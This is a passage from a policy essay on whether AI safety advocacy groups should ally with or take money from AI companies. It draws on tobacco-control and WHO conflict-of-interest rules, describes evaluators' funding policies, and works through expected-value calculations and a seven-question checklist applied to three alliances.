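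Countries in the treaty must consider the guidelines when interpreting their obligations, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Brief Summary of WHO FCTC Articles and Key Provisions of their Guidelines* (2026). The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. If Congress had followed the guidelines in 2009, it would have had to deny the industry its seats on the FDA's advisory committee. It would also have had to reject the bill itself, because health groups had negotiated its terms with Philip Morris.

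The guidelines assume a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry and public health. Anyone who assumed the same kind of conflict with AI developers would have to reject the voluntary White House accord, and also SB 53, because Anthropic gave technical help with the bill.

In *The Perils of Partnership* (2019), the bioethicist Jonathan Marks argues that governments should normally keep their distance from companies in other industries too. His main reason, given in the WhoWhatWhy interview *How Public-Private Partnerships Are Killing Us*, is that partners look for common ground, so they set aside any measure the company would refuse, even one that might solve the problem. Marks expects good regulators to clash often with companies, and he worries about a regulator if the companies it regulates never complain.

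His advice suits a regulator better than an advocacy group. A regulator that declines a partnership can still inspect the company, and legislators can question its executives at a hearing. An advocacy group has neither power, so it may learn nothing more about the company if it breaks off contact. But the point about common ground applies to advocates too. Common Sense Media's joint text with OpenAI, for example, left out families' right to sue.

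### Managing contact

The *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), adopted by WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, sets more flexible rules for WHO's own dealings with most industries. Before working with a company, foundation, university or non-profit, WHO staff find out who funds and governs it and what it expects in return. They then list the proposal's risks, such as undue influence over health standards, "whitewashing" of the partner's image or an advantage over its competitors. WHO should go ahead only if the benefits outweigh the remaining risks and the time and expense. It publishes basic information about its partners in an online register. It refuses to deal with tobacco or arms companies, and it accepts no staff on loan from any company.

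WHO can also treat a non-profit as a company if a company has enough influence over its money or decisions. This rule would probably apply to the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, since OpenAI was its only funder.

A critic at G2H2, a network of health campaigners in Geneva, objected that the framework sets no limits on conflicts of interest beyond those involving tobacco and arms. The framework defines a conflict of interest in general terms but leaves staff to decide how serious each one is. Staff who want a partner's money can easily persuade themselves that the benefits outweigh the risks. An outsider can check much more easily whether WHO has kept a promise to refuse tobacco money than whether it weighed a food company's offer fairly.

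Simon Chapman, an Australian tobacco-control researcher, would decide by industry (Chapman, 2019). He would refuse to work with industries that do great harm overall, such as tobacco and gambling, but thinks cooperation with makers of vaccines and renewable energy is urgent. For the large group of industries that do both good and harm, he thinks researchers who declare their interests and stay sceptical can work with companies. He also quotes Sandro Galea of Boston University, who recommended Marks's book but rejected its conclusion. Galea thought public health could not disengage from companies and should use the book to make better partnerships.

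Most people would put AI in Chapman's middle group, but those who think frontier development could end in extinction would put it with tobacco. A safety group doesn't have to settle this for the whole industry. It could work with a developer on how to report incidents, because both want to know about new dangers, and stay independent of the developer when legislators decide how fast it may improve its models.

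### Working with companies but refusing their money

The Environmental Defense Fund helped to launch the climate partnership USCAP, so it doesn't object to contact with industry. But its *Cause marketing and fundraising requests* rules out donations from any company that takes part in its programmes or could benefit from measures it promotes. It also rules out donations from entire industries, including oil and gas, electric utilities and chemicals. Under these rules, the Sierra Club could not have taken Chesapeake's money, and Public First Action probably could not have taken Anthropic's, because Anthropic might benefit from the policies the group promotes.

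Environmental Defense Fund's *Corporate giving policy* is looser outside the United States, where the group may accept corporate gifts after a review, partly because local donors can help it win acceptance from policymakers. Even there, it refuses gifts from companies that stand to gain directly from its advocacy.

Money may be a separate danger. Chapman cites a 1998 study of researchers who had written about a class of heart drugs. Of those who defended the drugs' safety, 96% had financial ties to manufacturers, compared with 37% of the critics. Companies may have chosen researchers who already agreed with them, but choosing researchers this way can also mislead readers.

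Refusing corporate money doesn't fully protect a group from industry influence. Wealth made in an industry can still reach the group through a family foundation that no company controls. The Environmental Defense Fund, for example, has received millions of dollars from the foundation of Walmart's founding family. A group can also concede too much to companies without taking their money, as critics said the environmental members of the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) did.

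### What AI safety groups have adopted

AI safety groups disagree about whose donations they can safely accept. METR refuses money from AI companies and donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. AI Now has refused corporate donations since mid-2022. Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, refuses money from corporations and from executives at frontier developers. But Encode says on its *Donate* page that it has received gifts from ordinary employees of all these companies, who "strongly wish to see their own industry regulated".

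METR and Encode differ partly because they do different work. A METR report could move the share price of a donor's employer, while Encode campaigns for laws that its donors expect to constrain their employers. But Encode's distinction between executives and other staff means less now that many Anthropic employees hold shares worth millions of dollars. A limit on the size of each gift would address this better than a rule about job titles.

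Evaluators also disagree about whether to charge the companies whose models they test. METR does not, but Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, charges a market rate. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and any grants from companies Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

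FAR.AI, a research non-profit, also charges for its work because it thinks working for free would subsidise private companies. According to *We are committed to transparency*, it limits income from for-profit developers to 10% of its revenue. It often signs agreements that stop it from discussing tests of unreleased models, but it will not sign away its right to comment on public ones.

Each policy leaves the company some power over the evaluator. A company can withdraw METR's access to models, hire someone other than Apollo next time, or cut FAR.AI's revenue by up to a tenth. FAR.AI's rule is the easiest to check because it sets a numerical limit, and FAR.AI promises to publish the share of its revenue that comes from developers.

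None of these policies clearly excludes philanthropists who invest in AI companies. METR and Encode have both received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn uses to make donations.

### Seven questions

An observer can combine these rules into seven questions. Somebody who distrusts both partners should be able to check the answers.

| Question | Where to find the answer | Warning sign |
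|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text? | Dated drafts and letters asking for changes | Nobody will say who asked for an important change |
| What did the ally give up? | The company's conduct before and after | It promised only what it already did |
| Do partners and the public know about the money? | Invitations, announcements and official filings | Partners learn about it from a journalist |
| What share of the budget comes from one donor? | The group's accounts | The group would have to close without that donor |
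| Does the group still criticise its ally? | Its statements about the ally and the ally's rivals | It criticises only the rivals for the same conduct |
| Can the group leave? | The agreement, and what the group would lose | Leaving would end its main campaign |
| Who is missing from the table? | Groups that worked on the issue before the alliance | The partners never invited those likely to object |

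A bad answer does not prove capture, but it shows where an alliance could go wrong, and often what would fix it.

Disclosure is the easiest fix, but it often fails. *Beyond Disclosure* (Marks 2020) cites a study of patient groups that advised NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service. NICE's committees knew about fewer than a quarter of the groups' relevant financial ties, and its rules did not require disclosure of almost two-thirds of them. Disclosure can even make advice worse. In an experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues, also cited there, advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they had to disclose the conflict, and their listeners did not discount the advice enough. Marks concludes that governments should not let disclosure replace separation from industry. For an advocacy group, this means that announcing a large gift does not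 remove the need to limit its size.

Nobody has shown what share of a budget is safe. FAR.AI's 10% is cautious, but a group's savings matter too. If a group gets 40% of its income from one donor and has a year's spending in the bank, it could cover the gap for two and a half years after the donor left. A group with the same donor and no savings would have to start laying off staff immediately, so it has much more reason to avoid a quarrel with the donor.

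### The break-even calculation

The seven questions help to estimate what an alliance costs. A group also needs to estimate what it gains.

Suppose a group acting alone has a 20% chance of winning a law worth 100, on whatever scale it uses for public benefit. The expected value is 0.2 × 100, or 20. With a company's support, it would have a 50% chance of winning a weaker law worth 60, for an expected value of 0.5 × 60, or 30. The alliance is therefore worthwhile only if the harm from the group's lost independence is less than 10 on the same scale.

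Further concessions can eliminate this gain. If the company's terms reduce the value of the law to 40, the expected value with the ally is also 20 and the group gains nothing. The group also gains nothing if the law is still worth 60 but the company raises its chance of passing only to 33%.

The group loses independence whether or not the law passes, as the environmental members of USCAP found. It can estimate this loss by considering how the alliance would affect its later campaigns. Suppose it expects to fight three more, each for a law worth 100 with a 20% chance of success. If the alliance makes people trust the group less and lowers each chance to 16%, the group loses 4 in expected value per campaign, or 12 in all, which is more than the 10 it gained.

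The result can reverse if the group has time to try more than once. The table shows the expected value if it can try again whenever a bill fails but stops once any law passes, assuming that delay does no harm.

| Attempts available | Acting alone | With the ally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 36 | 45 |
| 3 | 49 | 53 |
| 4 | 59 | 56 |

If a group gets four attempts, holding out for the strong law is better even before counting any independence it would lose by joining the alliance. So a group that expects to campaign for decades has more reason to refuse a weak compromise than one that expects AI to become dangerous within a year. The case for the alliance is stronger if a weak law leads to a stronger one, as some supporters of SB 53 hope, but a weak law might instead persuade legislators that they have dealt with the problem.

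### When a federal law replaces state laws

Companies often want a federal law to pre-empt state laws in return for their support. Suppose existing state laws are worth 30, and the weaker federal law, worth 60, would cancel them. Passing it would add only 30 to existing protection. If the alliance gives the law a 50% chance of passing, the alliance has an expected value of 15. Acting alone for a strong law that left the state laws in place would still be worth 20, so the alliance is worth 5 less, even before counting any independence the group gives up.

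In this example, the gain disappears once the cancelled state laws are worth 20. If they are worth 30, the federal law must be worth more than 70 to justify the alliance. Public First Action's position on pre-emption follows similar reasoning.

A group should also count the future state laws that a deal would block. The 1965 compromise on cigarette warnings, for example, blocked any later action by states on advertising. Nobody can reliably estimate the value of such laws, but leaving them out amounts to valuing them at zero.

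Advocates may also have a better chance without a deal than they think. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* attributes the result to opposition that senators believed was genuine, including from conservatives such as Steve Bannon. But blocking a federal ban is easier than passing a federal law, so this success is weak evidence about the 20% in the example.

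### Errors in the estimates

A group has to guess most of these numbers. If the weaker law could be worth anything from 40 to 80, the gain from the alliance could be from 0 to 20, and the calculation does not settle whether the alliance is worthwhile. It can still help people identify where they disagree. Two advocates who both expect a bill to pass may disagree only about its value, and they could make progress by comparing its text with the harms they want to prevent.

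Advocates who meet executives regularly may overrate what their allies can deliver, as USCAP's environmental members did with Republican senators. If a group thinks an ally will raise the chance of success to 50% but the true figure is 35%, the expected value falls from 30 to 21 and almost all of the gain disappears. The group could write down beforehand which votes or changes of conduct it expects the ally to deliver, and ask someone outside the alliance to check later. Groups that refuse alliances can overrate their chances alone, so they should also write down their predictions and have an outsider check them.

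The estimates also go out of date. Stan reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November 2026 lost. Public First, which had an interest in saying so, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". If the election raised a group's chance of winning the strong law alone from 20% to 30%, the group would no longer gain anything from the alliance in the example. A group that negotiated its terms before the election should therefore recalculate, which Glantz and colleagues thought health groups failed to do in 2009.

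A group that joins an alliance may also harm others that had no say in the decision. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration watched where AI safety groups got their money and readily dismissed advice they could link to the field's main funders. Suppose an alliance produces a gain of 10 and the group that joins it loses 4, so the group thinks it is ahead by 6. If five other safety groups each lose 3 because officials trust them less, the losses total 19 and the alliance does more harm than good.

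Outsiders group very different donors together. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and groups that do not name their donors. The total combined Anthropic's money with money from Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who backed the other side. The report described it all as part of "an open effort to elect candidates", although Anthropic had barred that use of its gifts. A reader could easily conclude that the advocates and their opponents were doing the same thing.

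Groups that refuse to compromise can harm others too. Leicht worried mainly that a popular protest movement would discredit the experts who negotiate with officials. He thinks radical groups help moderate ones only when the public can clearly tell them apart, which is harder if they share funders.

The calculation should also include what else a group loses by refusing an alliance. METR's founder, Barnes, has explained that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff but takes no payment from them. Its donors therefore have to cover those salaries. If refusing an ally's money forces a group to lay off researchers and lowers its own chance of success from 20% to 15%, acting alone is worth only 15 and the alliance's lead grows to 15. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI work and more technical expertise in civil society, both of which would make it easier for a group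 to refuse.

### Three alliances compared

The table applies the seven questions to SB 53, the joint children's measure as the partners proposed it in January 2026, and Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action.

| Question | SB 53 | California children's measure | Gifts to Public First Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text? | Mostly the legislature; the source of some late changes is unknown | The two partners, in private | The group chose its policies before the first gift |
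| What did the ally give up? | Little at first | Some freedom, but it avoided a new right to sue | $40 million, but no change in conduct |
| Do people know about the money? | No payment to the sponsors is known | Only from a state filing that partners had not seen | Yes, but Anthropic explained the limits late |
| One donor's share | No dependence on Anthropic is known | 100% of the campaign committee | At most about 40% in July |
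| Does the group still criticise its ally? | Yes, at least two sponsors criticise AI companies | Yes, though mostly in general terms | Unclear |
| Can the group leave? | Yes | Only by giving up its measure | Yes, but at a high price |
| Who is missing? | Few of the usual advocates | Groups already working on the issue | Groups that want AI development to stop |
| Verdict | Worth its cost | Not worth its cost as written | Acceptable if the group reduces its dependence |

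The alliance behind SB 53 was justified because the bill's sponsors gave up almost no independence to get Anthropic's support, so even a small increase in the bill's chances would have been enough. This does not mean that the law is strong. By July 2026 even Anthropic thought that "transparency alone is insufficient" and wanted governments to be able to block dangerous models. The judgment about the alliance would change if documents showed that the sponsors had given up the audits in exchange for Anthropic's support.

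The children's measure does worst on these questions. If its critics were right that it would have weakened existing state protections, it also has the same problem as pre-emption, and the partners would have had to subtract the value of those protections from any gain they claimed. They could have avoided most of the warning signs by inviting the other groups before agreeing on a text and being open about OpenAI's money.

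Public First Action is harder to judge because its alliance with Anthropic isn't tied to a single bill whose value can be assessed. Anthropic's restriction on its gifts does not keep the group out of elections, since by July the group had ties to three super PACs, according to Axios (2026). The group could address some of the doubts by publishing Anthropic's share of its income each year and capping that share. Its independence will be easier to judge once it has to decide whether to support a rule that Anthropic opposes.
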